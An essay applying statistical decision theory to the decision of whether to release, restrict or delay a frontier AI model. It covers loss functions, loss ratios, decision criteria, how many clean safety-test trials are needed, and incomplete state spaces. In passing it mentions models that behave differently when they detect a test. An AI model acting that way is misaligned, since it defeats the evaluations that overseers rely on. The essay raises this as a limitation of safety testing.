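# Can a loss function for frontier AI safety decisions be written down in advance?

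## What is a loss function, and why does judging a decision rule require one?

In decision theory, a loss function is a table or formula that measures how bad each available action would be in each possible state of the world. Statisticians use it to compare plans for acting on uncertain evidence, and they judge a plan better if it leads to smaller losses. The idea developed in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s and has since spread to economics, operations research and machine learning.

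It bears on a decision that AI companies now face regularly. A developer has trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, and has to choose what to do with it. The company can release the model to everyone, restrict it to a small group of vetted users, or withhold it and do more safety work. Nobody knows for certain whether the model is dangerous, for instance whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. What the company has is test results. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes. (In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model before real attackers do.)

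Test results can be wrong, so the developer can make two kinds of mistake. It can release a dangerous model, or it can hold back an acceptable one and deprive people of something useful. How reassuring the results must be to justify a release depends on how bad the first mistake is compared with the second, and the loss function specifies that comparison. It is far from obvious that anyone can write a loss function down in advance for a frontier model, because the dangers are hard to list and people disagree about how much the outcomes matter.

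### Wald's framework

The mathematician Abraham Wald set out the theory in a 1939 paper. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, he pointed out that the two major statistical problems of the time, testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, were both special cases of a more general problem, making a decision from data. Recent accounts keep his structure almost unchanged. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, describe it as a game against nature, in which a decision-maker chooses without knowing the true state and then incurs a "prespecified" loss.

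The framework has five parts. A state is one way the world, including the model, might be, described in every respect that matters to the decision. The states must exclude one another and together cover every possibility, a condition that the handbook chapter *Decision Theory* includes in its definition of a decision problem. An action is one of the decision-maker's options. The evidence is whatever the decision-maker sees before choosing, and the theory requires the probability of each result in each state. The loss function L(s, a) assigns a number to action a in state s. A decision rule d specifies an action d(x) for every result x that the evidence might show.

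Wald judged the rule as a whole. In any one state the evidence can come out in several ways, so the same rule will sometimes lead to a small loss and sometimes to a large one. He took the average, which is the expected loss:

expected loss of d in state s = Σ P(x | s) × L(s, d(x)), summed over all possible results x.

This gives one number for each state. Most of the difficulty in choosing between rules comes from not having a single overall number.

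Expected loss also averages over results that the test could have shown but didn't. It therefore describes a procedure and guarantees nothing about the single case, a point that Opocher (2026) makes repeatedly in *Producing Policy Recommendations* to economists who want to use the theory. This is a little uncomfortable for a developer with one model to release, because if a dangerous model passes the test, the world bears the full loss, not the average. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, mention summarising the spread of losses by quantiles instead, which would let a cautious developer look at the largest losses, but they add that this alternative has received little attention.

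### Other uses of "loss" and "risk"

People who train neural networks also minimise what they call a loss, which measures how far a network's predictions are from the right answers in the training data. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. For a language model, the loss is roughly how low a probability the network gave to the word that actually came next.

In their paper on predictive algorithms, Dominitz and Manski show that two common measures of prediction error, mean squared error and the misclassification rate, are special cases of Wald's loss in which the action is the prediction itself. Deciding whether to release a model is different from making a prediction, so it needs a different loss. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) illustrates the difference with someone who must use a temperature forecast to decide whether to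 salt a parking lot. Squared loss measures how accurate the person's belief about freezing is. A separate payoff table scores the person's decision, and only that table accounts for the price of salt or the harm of a broken hip. The difference is greater for AI, because a model with a very low training loss may be more capable and therefore more dangerous.

"Risk" also has several meanings. Statisticians who follow Wald use the word for expected loss. In discussions of AI, "model risk" means the probability and severity of harm from releasing or using an AI model. In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines the same phrase as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions that rely on a model's output. By "model" it means a quantitative method of the kind a bank might use to price loans, and it explicitly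 excludes generative AI. Many economists maximise welfare or utility where Wald minimised loss, but this is only a difference of sign.

### The release decision in numbers

Suppose, for example, that a model is in one of two states, dangerous or acceptable, and the two possible actions are release and delay. The losses are as follows.

| Action | Model is dangerous | Model is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
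| Release | 1,000 | 0 |
| Delay | 0 | 10 |

The figures are invented and the unit is arbitrary. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number would not change any ranking, so only the ratio between the losses from the two mistakes matters. Kaur and others call this the loss ratio.

The developer also has a safety test that passes 20% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. With two possible results and two actions, there are four decision rules.

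| Decision rule | Expected loss if dangerous | Expected loss if acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 1,000 | 0 |
| Release if it passes | 200 | 1 |
| Always delay | 0 | 10 |
| Release if it fails | 800 | 9 |

In the second row, a dangerous model passes 20% of the time, and each time the developer releases it, for a loss of 1,000, so the average loss is 200. An acceptable model fails 10% of the time, and each failure leads to a needless delay, for a loss of 10, so the average loss is 1.

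The last rule is absurd because another rule dominates it. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. "Release if it passes" dominates "release if it fails", since 200 is less than 800 and 1 is less than 9. Almost everyone agrees that a decision-maker should reject dominated rules, but this removes only one of the four. None of the other three dominates another, and it is normal for no single rule to be best. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that cases where a best rule exists "are rare and uninteresting."

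To go further the developer needs a criterion that turns a row of the table into a single number. Three are standard.

The Bayes criterion weights the states by their probabilities. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous. "Release if it passes" has an average loss of 200p + 1(1 − p), and "always delay" has an average loss of 10(1 − p). The first is smaller when 209p < 9, that is, when p is below about 4.3%. So a developer who starts out thinking there is a 2% chance of danger should use the test, and one who starts out at 10% should delay whatever the test shows. (If p is below about 0.12%, "always release" is better than both, because even a failed test would leave the danger too unlikely to justify a delay.)

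The developer reaches the same limit by waiting for the test result before deciding what to do. In Kaur's version, the developer deploys when the probability of danger times the loss from an unsafe release is no greater than the probability of an acceptable model times the loss from an unnecessary delay. With losses of 1,000 and 10, the developer releases the model only if the probability of danger is at most 1 in 101, or about 1%. A model that started at 4.3% and then passed the test is almost exactly at this 1% threshold.

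Minimax doesn't use the probability of danger. The developer takes the larger of each rule's two expected losses and chooses the rule for which that figure is smallest. The figures are 1,000 for always releasing, 200 for following the test and 10 for always delaying, so the developer always delays. This would be the choice even if the chance of danger were one in a million, and it makes the test pointless. The statistician Leonard Savage called minimax "ultrapessimistic" for results like this.

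Savage himself suggested minimax regret. The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action in the same state, so it measures only the loss that a better choice would have avoided. The developer then chooses the rule with the smallest maximum regret. In this example, the correct choice has a loss of 0 in both states, so regret equals loss and the answer is again to delay.

The two criteria can disagree, though. Suppose an unrelated accident adds a loss of 300 whenever the model is acceptable, whatever the developer does. The worst loss from following the test becomes 301 and the worst loss from delaying becomes 310, so minimax switches to the test. The accident doesn't change the regrets, because no choice could have prevented it, so the regret criterion still favours delay. It seems hard to defend a criterion whose recommendation changes because of an accident the developer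 can't influence, which is a fair argument for regret. But regret depends on what would have happened under the action not taken, which can be read from a table but usually can't be observed in practice. This is why Koch and Imai class regret as a "counterfactual" loss and spend most of their paper on when such losses can be estimated from data.

None of the three criteria is generally accepted. Dominitz and Manski find the Bayes criterion appealing only when there is a credible basis for the probabilities, and they prefer minimax regret because a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state. People disagree about the probabilities for a new frontier model, so their reservation about the Bayes criterion has some force. But in the example, a developer using minimax regret would ignore a fairly informative test, which many people would find hard to accept.

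### How the ranking depends on the loss

If the loss from releasing a dangerous model rises from 1,000 to 100,000 and nothing else changes, the expected loss of "release if it passes" in the dangerous state rises from 200 to 20,000, and the Bayes limit falls from 4.3% to about 0.045%. For a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, this changes the decision. Under the original loss function, following the test has an average loss of about 5 and delaying has an average loss of 9.8, so the developer should follow the test. Under the new one, the figures are about 401 and 9.8, so the developer should delay, even though the model, the test and the probability are the same.

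Minimax is sensitive too, though showing this takes a change in the other direction. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model were only 40, the worst figure for following the test would be 8. That is below the 10 for delaying, so minimax would recommend following the test.

Judging rules by their error rates, which a laboratory can at least measure, still requires the developer to choose a loss function. Counting errors assigns a loss of 0 to every correct decision and 1 to every wrong one. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered such simplified losses to be of theoretical interest. In the release example, the test then has an expected loss of 0.2 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe, while always delaying has losses of 0 and 1. The test is therefore the better rule under minimax, and under the Bayes criterion it remains better until the probability of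 danger reaches about 82%. Very few people would release a model under those conditions. The advice is reckless because this loss function treats a catastrophe and a late product as equally bad.

If the developer refuses to weigh the two errors against each other, it can compare rules only by dominance. Dominance rules out "release if it fails" for any positive losses, but it can't settle the choice between following the test and delaying, which is the choice people care about. Judging a decision rule therefore requires a loss function, or at least partial information about one.

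### What the decision-maker has to supply beforehand

The discussion above took the table as given, but in the theory the decision-maker has to draw it up. In their paper on superintelligence, Dominitz and Manski write that the state space, the set of all states under consideration, "must be specified ex ante". They explain that decision theory studies choices among "known unknowns" rather than "unknown unknowns". The developer may be unsure which state is true but must have thought of all of them. Savage called a problem simple enough to allow this a "small world".

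The loss also comes from outside the theory. Dominitz and Manski treat the choice of what to maximise or minimise as a "metachoice", which the decision-maker makes before considering any action and which is a given in the theory. *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012), a critique of the framework, casts doubt on the same assumption, that the decision-maker does not know the true state but "knows" the loss from each action in each state.

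The list of states matters because the calculation can be done with any table, even one that omits a state. If the developer leaves out the dangerous state, only the acceptable column remains, and "always release" dominates every other rule with a loss of 0. Dominitz and Manski make the general point that a decision-maker who uses a smaller than realistic state space will wrongly classify some actions as dominated. If the list has far too many states, actions that should be eliminated survive. They think intelligence consists largely in specifying a realistic list, and they admit that this only moves the vagueness into the word "realistic".

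In some settings, someone can supply the whole table, as the experimenter does in a laboratory study of human decisions. According to *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), such a study contains a finite set of states, a signal with a known relation to them, a set of responses and a rule that scores each response in each state. Companies can come close to this with routine launches. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) presents a method for deciding whether to launch a change or roll it back, in which stakeholders define the loss function. In the simplest version, they put a weight on each success metric and add up the weighted effects. The company already measures those metrics, so the stakeholders only have to agree on the weights.

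Losses are harder to specify for frontier models. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI releases, includes a cost of delay and a cost of defence, but these costs differ by laboratory and by release, and nobody can observe them directly. The paper therefore tries a range of values and looks for the band in which the decision is not trivial. It has this difficulty even though its model already specifies the states. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Blume, Easley and Halpern argue that most interesting decision problems don't come with a set of states or outcomes. In their alternative theory, both are subjective, as a person's probabilities are.

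### Three ways the requirement can fail

A developer can write down a loss function without knowing whether the model is dangerous. Wald's theory is designed to handle that kind of uncertainty, and better tests reduce it. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of uncertainty*, distinguish it from three other kinds, which they call state space, option and ethical uncertainty. Each of these can leave the developer without a usable table for a different reason.

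State space uncertainty means that the list of states is incomplete or that nobody knows how to complete it. For example, the developer might define "dangerous" as giving real help with weapons, and then a type of harm might occur that nobody had considered. The developer would have assigned that harm no probability, not even a low one, because it was unaware of the possibility. It could make the list complete by definition, by calling the two states "dangerous in some way" and "not dangerous in any way". But then the single figure of 1,000 would have to cover harms that no one has imagined, and it is hard to see how anyone would arrive at that figure.

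Under option uncertainty, the developer has listed the possible states but doesn't know what an action would lead to in one of them. For example, even if everyone agrees that a model can help design a pathogen, releasing it might lead to an epidemic, or it might lead to nothing because nobody tries or the attempt fails in the laboratory. The developer could split that state into finer states until each has only one outcome, but that brings back the problem of listing them all.

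Ethical uncertainty concerns the value of the outcomes. Two members of a company's board might agree on the 2% chance of danger, the test's error rates, and exactly what a bad release would do to the world, but one might enter 1,000 in the table and the other 100,000. By the Bayes criterion, the first should follow the test and the second should delay. Further testing of the model would not show which number is right.

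## What does a wrong estimate of a model's risk cost?

Before a board can debate the size of a loss, someone has to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous, and the estimate will usually be wrong. A safety team might put the probability at 0.5% when a flawless reading of the same evidence would give 5%. If the developer knew how much harm such an error does, it could decide how much testing to pay for and which direction to err in when unsure. One way to measure the harm is to apply a standard formula to the gap between the estimate and the truth. The other is to work out what the developer would do because of the error, and how much worse that is than the best action.

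Any particular model either is dangerous or isn't, so "true probability" needs some explanation. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) treats a probability as the relative frequency of something among future cases that meet certain conditions. In that sense, a true probability of 5% means that one in twenty models that produce evidence like this is dangerous.

### Pricing the gap with a formula

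Squared error is the usual loss function. If Δ is the estimate minus the truth, the loss is Δ², so an estimate two percentage points too low or too high has a loss of 4. This symmetry seems wrong for model risk, because underestimates and overestimates do very different amounts of harm.

The LINEX (linear-exponential) loss removes the symmetry. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, credits it to Hal Varian, who introduced it in 1975 in a paper on real estate assessment. The formula is

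loss = b(exp(aΔ) − aΔ − 1).

The positive number b sets the scale of the loss, and a sets how lopsided it is and in which direction. If a is positive, the loss rises almost exponentially as the estimate gets too high and almost linearly as it gets too low. A developer who is more worried about underestimates would choose a negative a, which reverses this. When a is close to zero, the loss is nearly proportional to Δ², as in squared error.

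Suppose the developer measures risk in percentage points and chooses a = −1 and b = 1. An estimate two points too low gives a loss of exp(2) − 2 − 1, or about 4.4, while an estimate two points too high gives a loss of about 1.1. For errors of five points, the losses are about 142 and 4. For errors of a tenth of a point, they are almost equal.

With a loss like this, the developer should report a biased estimate. If the evidence leaves the true figure equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the best estimate is 2% under squared error and about 2.4% under LINEX with a = −1. This upward bias grows with the uncertainty. Zellner showed that, for a standard forecasting problem under LINEX, a deliberately biased forecast dominates the usual unbiased one.

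Zellner was writing about economic forecasters, almost all of whom, according to one survey, had underestimated inflation. Other researchers took such bias as evidence of irrationality. Zellner replied that a rational forecaster with lopsided losses would be biased on purpose, and he showed how to estimate the LINEX parameter *a* from a series of past errors. In principle, an outsider could use a laboratory's risk estimates in the same way to infer how much more it minds underestimates than overestimates. But Zellner conceded that past errors alone can't show whether a bias is deliberate or a mistake, and his method assumes that the forecaster has a LINEX loss.

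It is hard to see how a developer would arrive at a = −1. Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, derive the loss from the decision that the forecast is for. They find that squared error implies highly restrictive and rather unrealistic preferences. They reject the standard defence that any smooth loss is approximately quadratic for small errors. They propose "location-dependent" losses, which depend on the position of the forecast as well as its distance from the truth.

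### Pricing the action that follows

The release decision shows why position matters. Release is best while the true probability of danger, p, is below the limit found earlier,

p* = 10/1,010, or about 0.99%,

and delay is best above it. The developer doesn't know p and acts on its estimate. If the estimate and the truth are on the same side of p*, the developer does exactly what it would have done with the correct figure, and the error costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, it takes the worse action, and the cost is the difference between the expected losses of release, 1,000p, and delay, 10(1 − p):

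|1,000p − 10(1 − p)| = |1,010p − 10| = 1,010 × |p − p*|.

Here are four errors, priced in this way and by the two formulas.

| Estimate | Truth | Action taken | Best action | Cost of the action | Squared error | LINEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | Release | Release | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.9% | 1.1% | Release | Delay | 1.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 5% | Release | Delay | 40.5 | 20.25 | 84.5 |
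| 5% | 0.1% | Delay | Release | 8.99 | 24.01 | 3.9 |

The columns use different units, so only the order within each column is worth comparing. Squared error ranks the false alarm (5% when the truth is 0.1%) as the worst of the four, although it does less than a quarter as much harm as the missed danger above it. LINEX puts those two in the right order. Both formulas put the two small errors in the wrong order. Estimating 0.1% when the truth is 0.5% is a fivefold underestimate and does no harm, while the much closer estimate of 0.9% when the truth is 1.1% does 1.11 units of harm. No choice of a and b would fix this, because any loss that depends only on the gap and grows with it ranks a shortfall of 0.4 percentage points as worse than one of 0.2.

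Once an estimate is on the wrong side of the decision threshold, the size of the error doesn't matter. If the true risk is 5%, an estimate of 0.01% adds 40.5 to the expected loss, the same as an estimate of 0.5%. Varian's formula needed a parameter to make the loss lopsided, but here the lopsidedness follows from the entries in the loss table. Releasing a model that is certain to be dangerous adds 1,000, and delaying one that is certain to be acceptable adds 10.

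The losses from these errors depend on the values in the table. If a bad release carried a loss of 100,000, p* would be about 0.01%. The developer would then correctly delay in all four cases, and none of the four errors would add any loss. The errors would also add no loss if a bad release carried a loss of only 10, because p* would be 50% and releasing would be correct in all four cases.

The effect of a wrong estimate also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the developer can also restrict the model to vetted users, with a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and 4 if it is acceptable (these figures are also invented). Release is now best below about 0.44%, restriction from there to about 5.7%, and delay above that. Estimating 0.5% when the truth is 5% previously added 40.5 to the expected loss, but now adds nothing because restriction is best at both figures. Estimating 0.1% when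 the truth is 0.5% was previously harmless, but now adds 0.52 because the developer releases a model that it should have restricted. So nobody can calculate the loss from a given error before listing the actions and what each would lead to.

*Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* uses a problem with two states and two actions to argue that forecasts should be judged by the decisions they lead to. According to its abstract, weather forecasters have long used this idea, but standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention it.

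A defender of squared error could reply that a safety team often doesn't know which decisions its estimate will inform, and so needs a general-purpose measure. A theorem supports this reply, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the 1960s. Squared error is, up to a constant factor, the regret from a two-action decision averaged over every possible threshold with equal weight. The release example shows why. If we scale the two losses to add up to 1, an error produces a regret of |p − t| for any threshold t between the estimate and the truth, and none for any other threshold. Adding this up over all thresholds gives half the square of the gap between the estimate and the truth.

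Weighting all thresholds equally is a strange assumption for model risk, though. It puts half the weight on thresholds above 50%, which are used by people who think a needless delay is worse than the release of a dangerous model, and only about 1% on thresholds as low as the developer's. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, assumes a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues found that it was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 conferences whose papers they reviewed. They suggest averaging over a plausible range of thresholds instead.

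Mansouri and Arai (2026) show in *Deployment-complete benchmarking* that a model can score well on a benchmark and still lead to bad decisions. They took 15 public models that predict the formation energy of materials and used the predictions to decide whether each material's band gap, a different property, was above a certain level. These decisions were wrong for 20.3% of the candidates. In all 50 random splits of the data, the model with the lowest benchmark error was not the one whose predictions led to the best decisions. The error rate fell to 0.128% when they used the predictions only for clear cases and measured the band gap directly in the rest. This policy was cheaper as long as a measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision, so whether to gather more evidence also depended on the ratio of the two costs.

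Part of this gap comes from the set-up, since nobody designed formation-energy benchmarks to answer questions about band gaps. But safety benchmarks also measure a proxy, the number of harmful answers to a list of prompts, when the developer wants to know what will happen if it releases the model.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises evaluators to specify, before building a safety evaluation, which decision depends on it. It also points out that an overly strict evaluation holds back useful models and may lose people's trust, so that they ignore it when a real danger appears. This loss of trust is easy to leave out of the table. If including it raised the loss for a needless delay from 10 to 50, p* would rise from about 1% to 4.8%.

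### How many numbers the table needs

Having to fill in a whole table sounds like a heavy demand, but the release decision needed only the loss ratio. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, showed that a table with two actions and two states has essentially one degree of freedom as far as decisions are concerned. If L is the loss ratio, here 100, then

p* = 1/(1 + L) = 1/101.

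The same formula is used in unrelated fields. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to the choice between keeping a donated kidney in the usual allocation sequence and routing it elsewhere. If wrongly routing a kidney out of sequence is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, the kidney should stay when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds.

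Doctors also use the relation in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A developer who can't say how many times worse a bad release is than a delay could ask instead at what probability of danger it would stop a release. An answer of 1% would mean a loss ratio of 99. I suspect many people would give inconsistent answers to the two questions, since 1% and 0.1% feel much alike, but finding the inconsistency would still be useful.

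For larger problems, the count depends on which changes to a table leave every decision the same. O'Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, prove that two changes do. One is to multiply every entry by the same positive number. The other is to add a constant to all the entries for one state, because this makes every action worse by the same amount there. Their proof concerns choices that minimise expected cost, and the reasoning carries over to minimax regret, since an added constant cancels out of every regret. (It doesn't carry over to plain minimax, as the unrelated accident showed.)

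A table with *a* actions and *s* states has *a* × *s* entries. In each state, subtract the loss from delaying, so that the row for delay contains only zeros. This leaves (*a* − 1) × *s* entries. Then choose the unit so that one of the remaining entries has size 1. The number of independent numbers left is

(*a* − 1)*s* − 1.

Two actions and two states require one number, the loss ratio. Adding the option of restricting the model raises the count to 3. With three actions and six states, such as one acceptable state and five kinds of danger, it is 11. The count soon becomes unmanageable if the states are combinations of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts about a model make 1,024 states, and three actions would then require 2,047 numbers.

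The developer can use rough values for many of these losses, because an error in a loss, like an error in a probability, matters only if it changes the action. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that counts the same piece of evidence twice and so becomes overconfident. In their example, the distorted probabilities lead to no wrong decisions when all mistakes have the same loss, but to many when the losses are unequal. A safety team that treats two overlapping tests as separate evidence would make this kind of error, and with a loss ratio of 100 it could not assume that its decisions would be unaffected.

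Elkan also warns that costs should be measured from a consistent baseline. A well-known dataset on bank loans comes with a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. Elkan calls this table erroneous, and adding up its costs over different customers does give wrong totals. A bank using it would still make the right choice for each customer, because it differs from a consistent table only by a constant added to both costs in one state. The release table has the same property, so the developer can use it to choose an action but shouldn't add up its entries over a year's models and call the sum the total harm.

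Some outcomes need to be divided into finer categories before anyone can assign losses to them. In an invented example, Lehner and Yeo consider a clinic whose radiologists could use AI to read scans. If the clinic counts only right and wrong diagnoses, the AI raises expected utility from 0.18 to 0.40. They then separate errors the radiologist would have made anyway from errors caused by the AI, and add a penalty of 30 for a cancer missed because of the AI, which a later review would probably discover. Expected utility with the AI falls to about 0.15, below the 0.18 without it, although the error rates haven't changed.

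In one study, cars from the robotaxi company Cruise had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human ride-hail drivers. California still withdrew Cruise's licence after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in a way that a human driver would not have done. An AI developer might similarly have to split "released and misused" by whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model, and each split adds numbers to the table.

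### From a loss ratio to a number of tests

Kaur's paper shows how a developer that has a loss ratio can convert it into the number of test prompts a model must respond to without giving a single harmful answer.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about the model's harm rate, the share of test prompts that lead to a harmful answer. A dangerous model has rate h, and an acceptable one has the lower rate rh. Kaur sets r at 0.5 for the main results, so the acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often. Each clean trial multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − h)/(1 − rh), which is slightly less than 1. After n independent clean trials, the odds equal the starting odds multiplied by that factor to the power n.

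The developer releases the model if the final odds of danger are at most 1/L. The clean trials therefore have to multiply the starting odds by no more than

τ = 1/(L × prior odds),

which Kaur calls the evidentiary threshold. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − h)/(1 − rh)], or approximately −ln τ / [h(1 − r)].

If the loss ratio is 100 and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01, and the developer needs 915 clean trials if the dangerous harm rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Even odds are rather pessimistic. With the 2% chance of danger from the release example, the same formula gives 142, 1,426 and 14,266 trials respectively.

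L has a limited effect on the number of trials here because it enters through a logarithm. From even odds, raising the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of trials, whereas making the harm ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. Two board members whose loss ratios differ by a factor of 100 might therefore still agree on a testing budget, provided that it can cover the larger number of trials. They can't resolve their disagreement this way when the test is fixed and they have to decide on the result they already have.

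Existing benchmarks are far too small to test for rare harms. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, which is widely cited, has 520. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would give none on AdvBench 59.4% of the time. Kaur puts the feasible limit at 100,000 independent trials, but a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would require 921,028. Kaur nonetheless rejects the conclusion that benchmarks are worthless. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 458 prompts without a harmful answer, fewer than AdvBench contains, are enough to cut the odds of danger tenfold.

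More discriminating tests would help more than longer ones. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, rates Kaur invented for illustration. Three independent failed campaigns would then meet the threshold of 0.01. To measure the 90%, a laboratory would have to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. The 10% is even harder to measure because it requires models known to be acceptable.

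### What the calculation takes as given

The formula assumes that a model is in one of two known states, dangerous or acceptable, and the answer depends heavily on how the acceptable state is defined. With a loss ratio of 100, even odds and a dangerous rate of 1 in 100, the developer needs 459 clean trials if an acceptable model never gives a harmful answer, and about 4,560 if it gives one 90% as often as a dangerous model does. A model that helps with a weapon once in 20,000 prompts is also hard to call acceptable just because a dangerous one does so once in 10,000.

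Kaur also keeps L at 100 while the harm rate falls a hundredfold. If the harm is of the same kind, a model that causes it a hundred times less often should do roughly a hundredth of the damage, so L should fall to about 1. Starting from even odds, τ would be 1 and the developer would need no tests. Holding L constant makes sense if the rarer harms are correspondingly worse, which is plausible for weapons, but then somebody has to say how much worse each kind of harm is, which brings back the longer list of numbers.

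The harm rates themselves are assumptions. Kaur describes published estimates as sparse and stresses that a rate depends on the prompts and the scoring rule as well as on the model. In a comparison of AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Without some further assumption linking test prompts to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm rate after release. (The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble the prompts of real attackers, which nobody has collected publicly on a large scale.)

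*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a separate problem, which is that a released model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluators tried. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100,000 queries, a benchmark of 2,100 prompts would find none about 98% of the time, but a million user queries would produce around ten. If a single harmful answer could be catastrophic, the loss from releasing the model depends on how many people will use it, which a per-prompt rate does not include.

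Test prompts are rarely independent either, because their writers usually produce them from templates. Kaur gives the standard correction. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a benchmark is as informative as a set of independent prompts about 29% of its size, so the number of prompts needed rises from 915 to roughly 3,100. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test violates the assumptions more seriously, and adding prompts wouldn't fix that.

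Newer methods can reduce the number of trials needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a technique that samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to match the original. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and about 500 were enough to estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Kaur wrote that the results would have to change if someone showed that the number of trials can grow more slowly than the harm rate shrinks. A 10- to 20-fold reduction doesn't meet that condition unless it keeps increasing as harms get rarer.

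Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that such estimates come with no formal guarantee of accuracy. Their own method provides one, but only for a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. A developer can use a lower bound to justify holding a model back, but would need an upper bound to justify releasing it.

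Finally, the loss ratio L is an input, and the formula provides no check on it. It can't be inferred from a laboratory's behaviour either, because only the product of L and the prior odds affects the number of trials. A laboratory that thinks a bad release is 100 times worse than a delay, and starts from even odds of danger, must run the same number of trials as one that thinks it 9,900 times worse and starts from a 1% chance of danger. Evaluators who use Kaur's reporting template are therefore asked to publish both L and the prior odds next to the result.

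## What happens to the loss when the list of states is incomplete?

A loss ratio and a probability of danger can settle the release decision only if "dangerous" and "acceptable" together cover every possible state of the model. Savage, whose 1954 axioms are still the usual foundation for acting on subjective probabilities, thought people could meet this condition only in a small world. He wrote that using his theory anywhere else would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, accepts this restriction and compares economists who apply the theory everywhere to people who think the earth is flat because Euclid's geometry works over short distances.

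Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent but don't require her beliefs to be accurate. According to Binmore, Savage cared about consistency because checking for it improves judgement. A person starts with gut feelings, asks what she would believe if various things turned out to be true, notices contradictions and revises until they are gone. Savage did this himself in Paris, when someone pointed out that his answers to Maurice Allais's puzzle about gambles were inconsistent. This process produces both the person's probabilities and her utilities, since the theory derives them from the same choices. But she can finish it only if she can think through every piece of information she might later receive. Binmore considers this impossible in science, where "we cannot even guess what future state spaces may be thought reasonable."

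He has no objection to Bayesian methods in games, whose rules list the possibilities, or where similar probabilities have worked well in similar cases. A bank deciding on its ten-thousandth loan probably has such a record, but a developer with a model more capable than any before it has much less experience to rely on.

### When a short list is good enough

Read literally, Savage's restriction would rule out almost every real decision, because no list of states is complete. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) asked when a short list leads to the same choice as a complete one. They describe a state by which propositions are true and which are false, for example whether the fourth named storm of the year hits Galveston as a force five hurricane. They then compare a decision-maker who is aware of every relevant proposition with one who is aware of only some. Two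 conditions together guarantee that the less aware decision-maker's best choice is part of the fully aware decision-maker's best plan.

One condition concerns utility. If u₁ is the utility from listed matters and u₂ the utility from unlisted ones, the total must have the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂,

where k is a constant and both 1 + ku₁ and 1 + ku₂ are always positive. Unlisted matters can then add something to the total, and they can raise or lower the stakes of the listed decision, but only by the same factor for every listed action and state. The other condition is that the listed and unlisted facts are statistically independent. If k is zero, the total is a plain sum and independence is unnecessary.

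The unrelated accident in the first section, which added a loss of 300 whatever the developer did, is an example of the plain sum. It could never change the choice of a developer who minimises average loss. For the general case, suppose a model has a 0.5% probability of danger, so the expected loss is 5 from release and 9.95 from delay. Suppose also that an economic crisis, which the developer hasn't considered, would make every loss in the table ten times as large. If the crisis has a 10% probability regardless of the model, the expected losses become 9.5 from release and 18.9 from delay, and release is still better. If instead the crisis happens in 20% of the cases where the model is dangerous and in no others, the expected loss from release rises to 14 while that from delay stays at 9.95, so delay is better.

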